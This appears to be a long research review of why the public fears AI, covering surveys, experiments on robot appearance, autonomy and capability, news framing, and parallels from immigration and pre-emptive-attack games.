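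These figures count anyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so they are a poor measure of how worried people were. They also depend on the method. In the interviews with Claude users, who weren't given a list of harms, only about a fifth mentioned economic displacement. Differences between the samples may explain part of the gap, but a list probably also reminds people of dangers they seldom think about.

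The three leading fears are all older than modern AI. Factory machines took jobs, smartphones made people dependent, and social media spread false stories. People may partly be judging AI by their experience with these technologies. To fear AI on these grounds, they only need to believe it is capable enough to do the same damage.

In the survey, 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution. The federal government got 20% and independent experts got 43%. The result is more believable because Anthropic had little reason to want it, although YouGov's panel is made up of people who chose to join.

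If the grievance explanation is right, people will want a say in AI even if the technology doesn't frighten them. The survey supports this. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home. They were less worried than the public about every harm and trusted AI companies more, yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of the public. Pew found that experts and the public both wanted more personal control over AI and worried about lax government oversight, though they differed greatly in their enthusiasm for it.

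Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* and concluded that attitudes toward AI depend on the setting and on trust in institutions, as well as on how well a system works. A patient's trust in an AI diagnosis, for example, may come partly from trust in the hospital. Better performance might therefore do little to reassure someone who distrusts the institution using the system. People also tend to accept AI that assists human judgment more readily than AI that replaces it.

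### News, fiction and direct experience

Few people read benchmark results, so most learn about AI in other ways. Researchers have studied news coverage most closely, and Brauner and colleagues summarise several analyses of it. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz found more optimism than pessimism in three decades of AI coverage in *The New York Times*. Another analysis found that news reports often stressed benefits, played down risks and presented AI as superior to humans. Such coverage could lead readers to overestimate AI without particularly fearing it.

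Newspaper coverage of AI increased and became more negative after ChatGPT's release, according to a 2024 study of headlines by Pablo Sanguinetti and Bella Palomo that used an index of anxiety about AI. Many articles described AI as autonomous, mysterious and beyond human control. That description might come from films as much as from laboratories. Stephen Cave and two colleagues identified eight common stories about AI in Britain, four hopeful and four pessimistic, and found that even some of the hopeful ones often made people anxious.

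Such studies can show what people had the chance to read or watch, but not whether they believed it. An anxious public may also lead editors to choose anxious headlines. Experiments could separate this effect from the effect of coverage on public anxiety, but only 12.4% of the studies Biały and colleagues reviewed used survey experiments, while nearly 60% used ordinary surveys.

Using AI gives people direct evidence of what it can do, but what they see depends on where they work. By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, according to Wilmers and colleagues. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff and 26% of US adults said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less. Anthropic employees may therefore expect much faster change than office workers with a basic chatbot, and both expectations may be reasonable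 given what each group sees. But each group is generalising from one workplace, and Anthropic has gone unusually far in reorganising its work around AI.

### Whether companies exaggerate

Beliefs about AI also come from AI companies, which have a reason to exaggerate because impressive claims attract customers and investors. Their claims can be alarming too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that humanity was about to gain "almost unimaginable power". He also criticised warnings about AI from 2023 and 2024 that he considered sensational.

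He has also warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) contrasts this warning with the company's own analysis of a sample from two million Claude conversations, which found that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs. The two are compatible, since the warning was about the future. But in at least one survey of businesses, AI has so far led to fewer job cuts than expected. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. Still, 39% of the 2026 respondents expected cuts in the following year.

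Claims about what AI can do have a better record than claims about jobs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compared surveys of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023, and found that forecasts had moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. If researchers had been caught up in hype, they should have pushed their forecasts back as progress disappointed them. METR's later measurements also show rapid progress, at least in software work.

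Some company claims are hard for outsiders to judge. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. This figure comes from internal records, and eight times as much code is not necessarily eight times as useful, so it does not show that AI has improved eightfold. But AI agents can now complete much longer tasks, which is a reason not to dismiss the figure as advertising.

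Many people underestimate the AI they already have. Nearly all of Gallup's respondents used products containing AI, though most did not realise it. In February 2026, when AI agents could already do hours of technical work, Pew found that almost nobody thought of agents first when asked about AI. Someone whose idea of AI comes from a chatbot they tried in 2024 would probably be surprised by what current systems can do.

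The public also expects much less of AI than the people who build it do. If companies have been trying to persuade Americans that AI will soon make great discoveries and do most of their work, they have had limited success, perhaps because so few people trust them. Their statements may still have raised expectations, but a single survey can't show by how much.

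## Experiments that change what people believe machines can do

Surveys can show that people who expect more from AI also fear it more, but experiments are better at testing whether the expectation causes the fear. Researchers randomly assign people to receive different descriptions of a machine, some of which make it sound more capable, more independent or more human, and then ask everyone how threatened they feel. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups probably comes from the description. Most of these experiments test only perceived capability, since the machine's actual capability doesn't change.

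### Ability and human appearance

In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (2016), Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style video. It contained real footage of robots cleaning, driving and looking after old people, and a one-minute interview with a robot. The robot was either Geminoid HI-2, an android with skin, hair and clothes that closely resembles the engineer who built it, or NAO, which has arms, legs and a head but is plainly a machine.

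The robot and a narrator told about half the participants that the new generation of robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, and told the rest only that the robots could do these things. Participants then answered questions about robots in general, covering realistic threat, identity threat and support for robotics research.

| Average rating | Android, outperforms humans | Plainer robot, outperforms humans | Android, no comparison | Plainer robot, no comparison |
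|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic threat (1–7) | 4.88 | 4.25 | 4.33 | 4.49 |
| Identity threat (1–7) | 4.56 | 3.65 | 3.87 | 3.74 |
| Support for research (1–10) | 5.12 | 5.85 | 5.94 | 5.21 |

People felt more threatened only when they both saw a robot that looked human and heard the claim that robots outperform humans. Neither the claim nor the human appearance raised threat on its own. Among people who saw the plainer robot, those who heard the claim felt slightly less threatened than those who didn't, but that difference could easily be chance. Support for research showed a similar but weaker pattern. After hearing the claim, people who had seen the android were less supportive than those who had seen the plainer robot, though the difference was only just significant.

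The effects were small. The combination of appearance and ability explained about 2% of the variation in each of the three ratings. Among people who heard the claim, the average ratings of realistic threat for the two robots differed by about half the standard deviation of individual scores (a Cohen's *d* of about 0.5). If we picked one of these people at random from each robot's group, the one who had seen the android would feel more threatened about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the choice of robot made no difference.

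If people feared machines for their ability alone, the claim should have made them feel more threatened whichever robot they saw. But the claim may not have changed people's beliefs much. Computers had been beating chess champions for years, and both versions of the video said that the robots could play tennis and lift weights. A pilot study with 85 other people found that viewers considered the two robots about equally capable, but it didn't check whether the claim raised their estimate. Yogeeswaran and colleagues acknowledge that the robots may also have differed in friendliness, so human likeness may not fully explain why people responded to them differently.

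*I, Robot* reports three small studies of how a robot's appearance alone affects people's views of it. In these studies, 55, 60 and 67 people, mostly women of about 19, rated pictures of mechanical, humanoid and android robots. The more human the robots looked, the more participants thought they could damage people and human identity. Participants who saw a larger difference in potential damage between the types of robot also tended to see a larger difference in how far each type blurred the line between humans and machines. The researchers chose the pictures, so the evidence for the effect of appearance is experimental, but the evidence that blurring explains it is correlational. The questions also overlapped, since someone who could "easily mistake the robot for a real person" will naturally also wonder what separates robots from people.

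Participants in two of these studies also rated each robot's capacity to think and feel. These ratings mostly did not explain why androids blurred the line between humans and machines more than other robots. For mechanical robots, perceived capacity for thought and self-control correlated with perceived damage (0.37 in one study). The correlation for androids was 0.19, which could be due to chance.

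Human features can also make people more willing to work with a machine. Yan (2026), in *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate*, ran six studies in which 1,128 people in China considered having an AI or robot as a team member. Some read about an AI with a human name or imagined a more human partner, and others considered a more mechanical one. The more human version raised willingness to collaborate in four studies, with *d* between 0.36 and 0.68. It made no clear difference in another text-based study or in one that used pictures of robots. People also saw the more human robots in the pictures as less competent (*d* = −0.40).

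In two of the studies that asked people to imagine a partner, the more human version was also more adaptable and capable, so its ability may have been part of its appeal. Participants also read an article about AI. Ratings of realistic threat averaged 4.81 among those who read a more threatening article and 4.05 among those who read a milder one, but willingness to collaborate was about 4.1 in both groups. Yan doesn't treat this comparison as a test of threat because the two groups were separate samples that answered different questionnaires.

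In the picture study, people who thought machines threatened human uniqueness were less willing to work with the more humanlike robots than with the plainer ones. That result is correlational too. Yan asked about uniqueness last, so an unsettling picture could have caused both the sense of threat and the reluctance to work with the robot.

Most AI systems in the news have no body. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing them in human terms may make speculative dangers more vivid, but notes that researchers still need to test this.

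### Autonomy, control and whose interests a machine serves

A highly capable machine may still do only what people tell it to. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks, presenting the robots either as able to disregard human commands or as able only to follow them. People who saw the independent robots perceived more realistic threat and identity threat from robots in general. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Realistic threat often accounted for these reactions better than identity threat did.

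Here a change in description was enough to make people feel more threatened, even without a human face. But a robot that can disregard commands is disobedient as well as independent. People have good reason to be more wary of a horse that ignores its rider, even though it is no stronger than an obedient one.

Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019), in *Stay back, clever thing!*, also studied control. In virtual reality, 125 people met a character they believed was a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. Their sense of control over the situation and their attitudes to human uniqueness both predicted how threatened they felt, and people who felt more threatened were more averse to the system. Because the study was correlational, it can't show that giving people more control would have made them feel less threatened.

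Greater autonomy may make people more ambivalent about robots, not simply more hostile. *Robocalypse?* describes an experiment in which 163 German students read about a robot with high or low autonomy. Those who read about the more autonomous robot felt more torn about it, though this difference was not robust to statistical adjustment, and they didn't report more conflicting thoughts and feelings.

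Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025), in *Suspicious of AI?*, asked 300 Americans how autonomous and how intelligent they thought AI was, and how much they believed that powerful people secretly use AI to control the public or that AI itself is trying to take control. Belief in these conspiracy theories had a correlation of 0.32 with perceived autonomy but only 0.09 with perceived intelligence, and the smaller correlation could be due to chance. Perceived threat to society had a correlation of 0.28 with perceived autonomy and 0.05 with perceived intelligence.

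This counts against a simple capability explanation, but autonomy is partly a capability, and METR's time horizon is one measure of it. People may therefore be responding more to AI's growing ability to act alone than to its intelligence in general.

Zhao and colleagues then ran three experiments with descriptions of imaginary AI systems. The descriptions differed in whether the AI needed instructions or information from its users, and in whether it aimed to serve those users or the company behind it. The table shows how much each change moved the average answer on a seven-point scale.

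| Experiment | Threat to society, if AI works alone | Threat to society, if AI serves users | Conspiracy beliefs, if AI works alone | Conspiracy beliefs, if AI serves users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, 400 Americans | +0.65 | −0.34 | +0.91 | −0.64 |
| Banking app, 400 Americans | +0.21 | −0.55 | +0.54 | −0.50 |
| Shopping app, 400 Americans and 397 Chinese | +0.48 | −0.97 | +0.70 | −0.75 |

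The AI's autonomy explained between 3% and 9% of the variation in conspiracy beliefs, and its purpose between 3% and 6%. Purpose had a larger effect than autonomy on perceived threat in two of the three experiments. This fits the grievance explanation, since participants saw the same shopping app as more dangerous when it worked for its developers than when it worked for its users. In the last experiment, the effect of purpose also varied by culture, explaining about 14% of the variation in conspiracy beliefs in China but only about 1% in the United States.

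Some of this suspicion may have been a reasonable response to the description. The description of the more autonomous shopping app raised the possibility that it could invade users' privacy, and one of the conspiracy questions was whether governments or companies used the app to collect personal information. Average agreement stayed below the midpoint of the scale under every description, so even the more suspicious groups tended to reject the theories.

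### Losing to a machine

Grundke (2023), in *Head and Heart*, led some participants to believe that a machine had outperformed them, which is different from hearing that robots can beat humans at tennis. In one experiment, 104 German students joined a video call with a NAO robot and worked through 40 word puzzles. Whoever contributed more to the solutions would get preference in a draw for €25. Half the students were falsely told that the robot had contributed 80% of the solutions, and the other half were falsely told that they themselves had. In a second experiment, 589 Germans did similar puzzles online with a simulated AI that had no body.

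Afterwards, participants rated statements such as "Soon, this robot will have higher status at work than I will have". Students who had lost averaged 3.64 on this measure of status threat, compared with 2.56 for those who had won (*d* = 0.89). In the online experiment, the averages were 2.96 and 2.39 (*d* = 0.40).

Believing that a machine is capable can therefore make people feel more threatened even when the machine doesn't look human. Yogeeswaran and colleagues may have found no such effect because few people's position depends on how well they play tennis. Grundke's participants, by contrast, compared themselves with a machine at a task they had just attempted, like the bookkeeper in the earlier example, who watched an AI system do her work.

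Two missing comparisons make the effect harder to interpret. Every group received feedback, so the effect could come as much from winning reassuring people as from losing threatening them. Also, nobody lost to another person, which might have threatened their status as much as losing to a machine.

People who felt a greater threat to their status were more willing to interact with the machine, although Grundke had expected them to avoid it. The correlation between status threat and willingness was 0.22 among the students and 0.27 online. In the online experiment, people who had lost to the AI were also more willing to interact with it than people who had won (averages of 4.79 and 4.12). Among the students, losing made no clear difference.

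The best predictor of willingness was how useful people found the AI, with a correlation of 0.68. A machine that is better than its user at a task is both a more serious rival and a more helpful tool. Judging from the correlations Grundke reports, the correlation between threat and willingness would fall from 0.27 to about 0.13 among people who found the AI equally useful. Usefulness therefore accounts for much but not all of the surprising link.

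The Claude users who gained the most speed from AI and also worried more about their work were in a similar position. But Grundke's participants had no job at stake, and the machine was there to help them. Willingness to use a good tool for 15 minutes is weak evidence of how people would react if an employer used the same tool to replace them.

Grundke's dissertation includes two other pairs of online experiments, which also found no simple link between ability and aversion. In one pair, with 335 and 536 participants, people found robots that could read thoughts eerier than robots that could read emotions, which humans can also do. In the other, with 559 and 396 participants, people watched videos of a human harming a robot. The robot's apparent incompetence and failure put them off, not its mental abilities.

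People can also respond to a capable machine by changing their idea of what makes humans special. In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues ran three experiments with 920 participants. When robots seemed more able to act as agents, people rated agency as less important to being human. Someone who makes this adjustment may feel less need to oppose the machines. Exposure to highly capable robots also increased the desire for well-defined social rankings, according to PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity people seek comfort*.

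### Fear of AI in particular jobs

The largest of these studies, *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* by Dong, Conway and colleagues, surveyed 10,000 people, 500 in each country, about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists. Everyone watched the same short video about AI, so the study was not an experiment and its results are correlational.

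Participants rated how much each job requires each of eight traits, including warmth, fairness, intelligence and imagination. They then rated how much of each trait AI could have "at its full potential", and how afraid they were of AI in each job. Dong and colleagues predicted that people would be more afraid where AI fell short of what the job required.

The prediction was correct, but the effect on individuals was tiny. Each additional requirement that AI met went with about one point less fear on a 100-point scale, and the number of requirements met explained only 0.4% of the variation in people's fear. When the researchers compared average fear for each occupation in each country, the same measure explained 40%. Averages are easier to predict because individual quirks, such as a habit of choosing high numbers, largely cancel out. The figure is also higher partly because some jobs cause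 more fear than others almost everywhere. AI judges, for instance, were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries. When the researchers accounted for such differences between occupations, the figure fell to 15%.

By themselves, beliefs about AI's potential explained less than 0.1% of the variation in fear, both for individuals and for countries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people fear AI for its power. They seem to be more afraid that AI in these jobs will lack something the work needs. However, several of the traits were about character, such as sincerity and tolerance. Asking whether AI could diagnose an illness or write a sound judgment would have tested the capability explanation more directly.

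Fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, where it averaged more than 64 points, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, where it averaged less than 53. A country's score on an index of AI investment, innovation and use did not correlate significantly with fear in any of the six jobs, although 20 countries are too few to detect a modest correlation.

Most participants also overestimated how afraid other people in their country were. In South Korea and the United Kingdom, rewarding accurate guesses didn't noticeably improve them. If people are more willing to act when they think others share their fear, as in Granovetter's model of riots, these overestimates could lead more people to act even when nobody's own fear changes.

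In *Beyond Overlap*, He, Lee and Yao (2026) surveyed 240 students and employees twice, 15 days apart. Those who identified more strongly with their use of AI tended to perceive less threat from it, especially if they also included AI in their sense of self. As with heavy users in the national polls, attachment may reduce fear, or fear may keep people from becoming attached.

### Warnings about AI

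Other experiments change the message about AI instead of the description of a machine. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines and their opening lines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, such as bias, or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

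Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, only 6% or 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, ratings rose by 0.31, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

These results support the perception explanation, because five headlines changed people's beliefs without any change in AI. But participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so a higher rating could mean that they thought AI was more powerful, or only that they thought a disaster was more likely. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. Another limitation is that the control group read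 nothing, so part of the effect may come from reading anything about AI, whatever the headlines said.

The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They found no consistent distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a borderline result. The third experiment, which had more participants, didn't reproduce it. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. Even if none were true, about three or four would pass the usual test of significance by chance, so the second experiment's unrepeated result deserves little weight.

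None of the studies described here randomly assigned some people to see what the best current AI systems can do and others to see something less impressive. The closest is the small classroom trial of a lesson on ChatGPT's limits, which had no comparison group. Researchers could easily test the effect of a forecast by telling a random half of a sample what Anthropic's staff expect of AI by 2030, telling the other half what the public expects, and comparing how afraid the two groups are. This would help show whether the public would be more afraid if it shared the expectations of people who build AI.

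### From ratings to actions

Nearly all of these studies measured attitudes shortly after people read a text, watched a video or finished a task. The effects may fade within hours or build up in people who see similar messages every day. Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite earlier research in which people got used to an android's unfamiliar appearance after a few interactions. Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly.

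Almost none of the studies measured hostile acts. Opposition to public funding for robotics is a political opinion, and signing the petition for responsible AI that Hoes and Gilardi offered to some participants is lawful. Humanlike robots may even provoke less aggression, despite making people feel more threatened. Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which people vandalised humanlike robots less, and treated them less harshly, than machine-like ones.

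Average threat levels are also a poor guide to the few people who might become violent. Suppose threat levels follow a bell curve and a frightening message raises everyone's level by half a standard deviation, about the gap between Yogeeswaran and colleagues' two robots after the claim. The share of people at least three standard deviations above the original average would rise from about 1.3 in 1,000 to about 6 in 1,000. A modest change in the average can therefore multiply the number of extremely frightened people, although most of them would still never attack anyone. An experiment the size of Yogeeswaran and colleagues' would probably miss the change, because the group that saw the android and heard the claim had 86 members and would more often than not include nobody that frightened.

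## Studies of perceived threat and hostility between people

Experiments with robots almost never give people a chance to do harm, but research on human groups does. That research also goes back much further, and it includes surveys of changing neighbourhoods, studies of votes and local laws, and games in which players can attack each other for money.

### Perceived numbers and real numbers

Immigration offers the closest parallel to the gap between perceived and measured capability, because researchers can compare how many foreigners people think there are with the actual number. *Population size, perceived threat, and exclusion* (Semyonov, Raijman and colleagues, 2004) made this comparison using a 1996 survey of the German public. The perceived share of foreigners predicted both perceived threat and support for excluding foreigners, while the actual share in a respondent's area predicted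 neither, contrary to an old theory that hostility grows with the size of a minority. Perceived threat accounted for the link between the perceived share and support for exclusion. *Perceptions and misperceptions* (Gorodzeisky and Semyonov) later examined 17 European societies and also found that mistaken beliefs about the number of immigrants mattered more than the real number.

One reason is that people know little about the population around them. Hopkins (2010), in *Politicized Places*, cites a study in which white Americans' estimates of their neighbourhood's racial make-up correlated at only 0.16 with the real figures. Even if those estimates correlated at 0.5 with hostility, the correlation between actual make-up and hostility would be just 0.08 if make-up affected hostility only through the estimates.

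The German result does not prove that overestimates cause hostility. Someone who already dislikes foreigners may notice them more and so give a higher estimate, and a single survey can't show which came first. Surveys about AI have the same problem, since fear may lead people to think AI is more powerful.

The actual size of an immigrant group is sometimes related to prejudice too. *Does Size Really Matter?* collected 487 estimates of this relationship from 55 studies. More than half showed no relationship, while some of the rest linked larger groups to more prejudice and others to less. The studies disagreed mainly because they measured group size and prejudice differently. *The diversity Wave* (Kaufmann and Goodwin, 2018) gathered 513 results from 171 studies and found that the size of the area also matters. In areas of 5,000 to 10,000 people, 65% of results linked greater diversity to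 less perceived threat, perhaps because residents there meet one another. In most larger areas, and in areas of under 1,000 people, results more often linked diversity to greater perceived threat.

### Sudden change and national attention

Hopkins argues that people overlook how many immigrants live nearby but notice when the number changes quickly. He thinks they connect the change with politics only if national news gives them a way to interpret it.

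To test this, he combined 11 surveys from 1992 to 2009, covering 15,851 people in 1,908 US counties. He measured national attention by counting stories about immigration on two television networks and in *USA Today* during the six months before each interview. When attention was high, people in counties where the foreign-born share had risen by seven points in a decade were 10 percentage points more likely to want less immigration than people in counties where it had changed little. Local change mattered much less when immigration was out of the news.

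Economic competition does not explain the timing well. The correlation between news attention to immigration and national unemployment was −0.13, so the issue was no more prominent when jobs were scarce. Hopkins also used a survey that questioned the same people before and after the September 11, 2001 attacks, and found that the influence of local change could appear and disappear within months. Because the survey followed the same people, hostile people choosing to live in particular places can't explain the result. At least 101 communities considered laws against immigrants in 2006, and sudden growth in the immigrant population was the best predictor of which towns did so. Hopkins is less sure about the role of national attention than about local change, because the 11 surveys cover only 39 separate months.

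*Acculturating Contexts and Anglo Opposition to Immigration in the United States* (2012) reports that growth in the local Hispanic population increased white residents' sense of threat where few Hispanic people had lived before, but reduced it where many already lived.

Kaufmann and Goodwin's collection gives some support to the idea that changes in diversity matter more than its level. Across all 513 results, 60% linked diversity to greater threat. The share was only modestly higher, at 70%, among the 83 results that measured a change in diversity. It was 90% among statistically significant results on change for native-born white people, but there were only 21 such results. These percentages also reflect only the direction of the effects, many of which could be small.

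Sudden local demographic change has not always won votes for candidates who oppose immigration. *Local demographic changes and US presidential voting, 2012 to 2016* (Hill, Hopkins and Huber, 2019) examined almost 32,000 voting precincts in seven states. Donald Trump, who campaigned against immigration, gained slightly less where the Hispanic population had grown most. After adjustment for other local differences, a precinct whose Hispanic share grew by ten points more than another's shifted towards the Republicans by 0.7 or 0.8 points less. The newcomers' own votes don't seem to be the reason, because the results were similar for immigrants without citizenship, who can't vote. Some hostility may not have shown up in the results, since party loyalty and other concerns also affect how people vote for president. The study also measured average shifts, so it could have missed some residents becoming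 more hostile while others became more welcoming.

If AI followed Hopkins's pattern, fear would depend less on how capable the systems are than on whether people see a sudden change while the news treats it as a problem. The Pew surveys fit this loosely. Concern jumped in 2023, when chatbots reached a public that had hardly used them, and levelled off once they were familiar. It did not rise again after 2024, when METR's doubling time became shorter, which suggests that speed alone does not frighten people.

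A new AI model reaches the whole country at once, so researchers can't compare fast-changing places with slow-changing ones. They can make that comparison with data centres, which are local, visible and often in the national news. If Hopkins is right, the rise in opposition that Annenberg found in 2026 should have been largest in counties where companies were building data centres, but researchers can't tell from national percentages whether it was.

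### Attacking out of fear

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, turned Schelling's problem of the householder and the burglar into a game played for money. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* describes the rules. Two people at separate computers each receive 1,500 yen. For 60 seconds, either can press a button that costs the presser 100 yen and the other player 1,000. The first press also disables the other player's button. If neither player presses, both keep all their money.

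A player earns nothing by pressing, but might do it out of spite (to finish ahead) or fear (to avoid becoming the victim). To separate the two motives, the experiment included a version in which only one side could press, so that player had nothing to fear but could still act out of spite. Almost half of the players pressed when both sides could, compared with 1 in 26 when the opponent could not.

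This is strong evidence that people will attack someone because that person can attack them, even without any sign that the person wants to. But racing to press first may also be tempting in itself, and making the opponent harmless removed both the race and the danger.

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* reports a second experiment, with 176 Japanese students and lower stakes. Players started with 1,000 yen and lost 500 if attacked. This time 19.3% attacked (30% of the men and 5% of the women).

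Lower stakes might have had this effect because they raised the chance of attack at which pressing becomes the better choice. Let *p* be the chance that the other player will press, and suppose that when both press, each is equally likely to be first. In the original game, holding back is worth 1,500 − 1,000*p* yen on average and pressing is worth 1,400 − 450*p*, so pressing is better once *p* passes about 18%. In the second game, where the opponent can do less damage, the threshold is about 33%. A player who saw a 25% chance of attack should therefore have pressed in the first game and held back in the second.

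By the same calculation, fear was justified in the original game, where so many people attacked that attacking was a sensible precaution. In the second game only 19% attacked, well below the threshold, and attackers finished on average about 40 yen worse off than players who held back. Those who attacked had either overestimated the danger or accepted a small loss to avoid risking a larger one.

The opponent's group made no difference to the attack rate. The researchers sorted the 176 students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and the rate was 19.3% against both the student's own group and the other one. Groups based on taste in art have no history of conflict, but *Does the Presence of Immigrants Increase Perceived Threat?* used a more realistic division. In that study, 1,153 Japanese participants played a similar game against either another Japanese player or an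 immigrant, and the opponent's group had no significant effect there either.

Other games also suggest that fear drives hostility. In Abbink and de Haan's *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (2014), two players build up earnings over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other, wiping out the victim's earnings and ability to strike back. The study found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust considerably reduced hostility. *What makes people go to war?* (Boehm, Rusch and Guererk, 2016) studied conflict between groups and found that people attacked first to protect their own side from a possible threat. When the researchers removed the threat from the other group, there was complete peace.

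However, fear does not always lead to attack. Song (2023), in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, tested a group version. Facing a possible attack made participants feel intense fear and intense hope, but it did not change how they behaved in the first of three experiments. Perhaps hope that the other side would hold back offset the fear.

### Attacking a rival that is growing stronger

The danger in all these games is immediate. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested a case where one side expects to become weaker later, which is closer to the fear that AI will become too powerful to resist. Chinese students played a game with two stages, each worth 10 tokens. In each stage, a "rising" player offered a share of the tokens to a "declining" player, who either accepted or fought. If they fought, the game ended, each side lost 5 tokens, and the winner took all 20. Only the declining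 player could start a fight, and therefore had no reason to fear attack.

In the main version, the declining player has an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only 30% in the second. Fighting early is worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. The rising player can hand over at most 10 tokens in the first stage and has little reason to be generous in the second, when the declining player is weak. A declining player who wants the highest average payoff should therefore fight in the first stage. In a second version, the chance of winning early is 70%, so fighting is worth only 9 tokens and an offer of 9 or 10 should be enough to prevent it. In a third version, the chance is 80% again, but the computer enforces whatever the rising player promises for the second stage.

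| Declining player's chance of winning early | Rising player's promise | Share who fought early |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | not binding | 56.6% |
| 70% | not binding | 41.0% |
| 80% | binding | 44.3% |

Declining players therefore attacked more often when they expected to lose more power, and less often when the rising player made a binding promise. When the rising player offered all 10 tokens in the first stage, 46.8% of declining players still fought in the first version and 25.1% in the second. Their distrust was reasonable, because rising players who reached the second stage of the first version offered only about half a token on average.

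These differences are much smaller than the theory predicts. Perfectly calculating players would always have fought in the first version and never in the other two. Some players may have preferred a guaranteed 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11 on average, and others probably rejected offers they thought unfair. Letting the players exchange messages or play repeatedly with the same partner also reduced fighting. Very high costs almost eliminated it when the rising player offered as much as possible at the start.

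The students knew the exact odds in both stages, but nobody knows how powerful AI companies will be in ten years. People would have to rely on their own forecasts instead of a known 30%, and the game's results give some reason to think that a more pessimistic forecast would make attack more attractive. The stakes in *Preventive Wars* were also low, since a session paid about $10 on average and nobody risked prison or injury.

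### Violent intentions and mistaken beliefs about the other side

Outside such games, perceived threat usually has milder effects. Makashvili and colleagues also asked students in their experiment with the invented Abirians about less intimate contact, such as having Abirians as friends or neighbours. On a five-point scale of reluctance, readers of the two threatening articles averaged 2.07 and 2.22, compared with 1.68 for readers of the neutral one. Even the threatened readers were therefore, on average, more willing than unwilling to have such contact. The articles explained 8% of the variation in reluctance about close relationships and the students' own religiosity explained another 15%, so people's existing characteristics can matter more than the threat they read about.

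Kunst, Becker and Studzinska (2026), in *The psychology of offensive and defensive intergroup violence*, report research in 58 countries that distinguished defensive from offensive extremist intentions. Defensive intentions were far more common, as a threat theory would predict, but they were associated mainly with narcissism and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends. Some people who say they would use violence to protect their group may therefore want to see themselves as its heroes, or may find defence a convenient excuse.

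If people prepare to fight because they think the other side is violent, correcting that belief should make them less willing to fight. Joseph Mernyk and colleagues tested this with American Democrats and Republicans in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (2022), a set of studies with 4,741 participants. Members of each party thought the other party's supporters were several times more favourable to violence than they really were. Telling some participants the true figures reduced their own support for violence by 34% in one experiment and their willingness to take part in it by 44% in another. Support was still lower about a month later.

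In terms of the button game, the correction lowered *p*, the probability people assigned to an attack by the other side. Average support for violence was already low, so the percentages make the change look larger than it was. The studies also measured what people said rather than what they did, and a month is short compared with the years over which political hostility builds up.

A similar correction might help with some beliefs about AI. Dong and colleagues found that people overestimate how much others in their country fear AI, so someone planning an attack may also overestimate public sympathy for it. Telling people how much support there actually is for violence against AI companies could weaken that expectation. Beliefs about the companies would be harder to correct, because some of those beliefs may be accurate. For example, someone who thinks AI developers expect to replace many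 workers can cite what Anthropic's chief executive has said about entry-level jobs.

### Does fear of machines turn people against each other?

Meleady and Hodson found that as British adults grew less anxious about COVID-19, they became less inclined to avoid immigrants but no less prejudiced against them. They measured avoidance by asking how close people would stand to an immigrant and how comfortable they would feel shaking an immigrant's hand. They measured prejudice by asking whether people agreed with statements such as "Immigrants should not push themselves where they are not wanted".

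People may have kept their distance mostly to avoid infection, and the researchers did not ask how close they would stand to other White Britons. But attitudes did change in earlier experiments that Meleady and Hodson describe, where reading about seasonal flu increased prejudice against immigrants among people who had not had a flu vaccination, but not among those who had. A brief reminder of danger may therefore affect attitudes in an experiment, while the slow easing of a real threat may not reduce established prejudice. If the same is true of AI, reassuring people about their jobs might not undo any hostility to outsiders that years of worry had produced.

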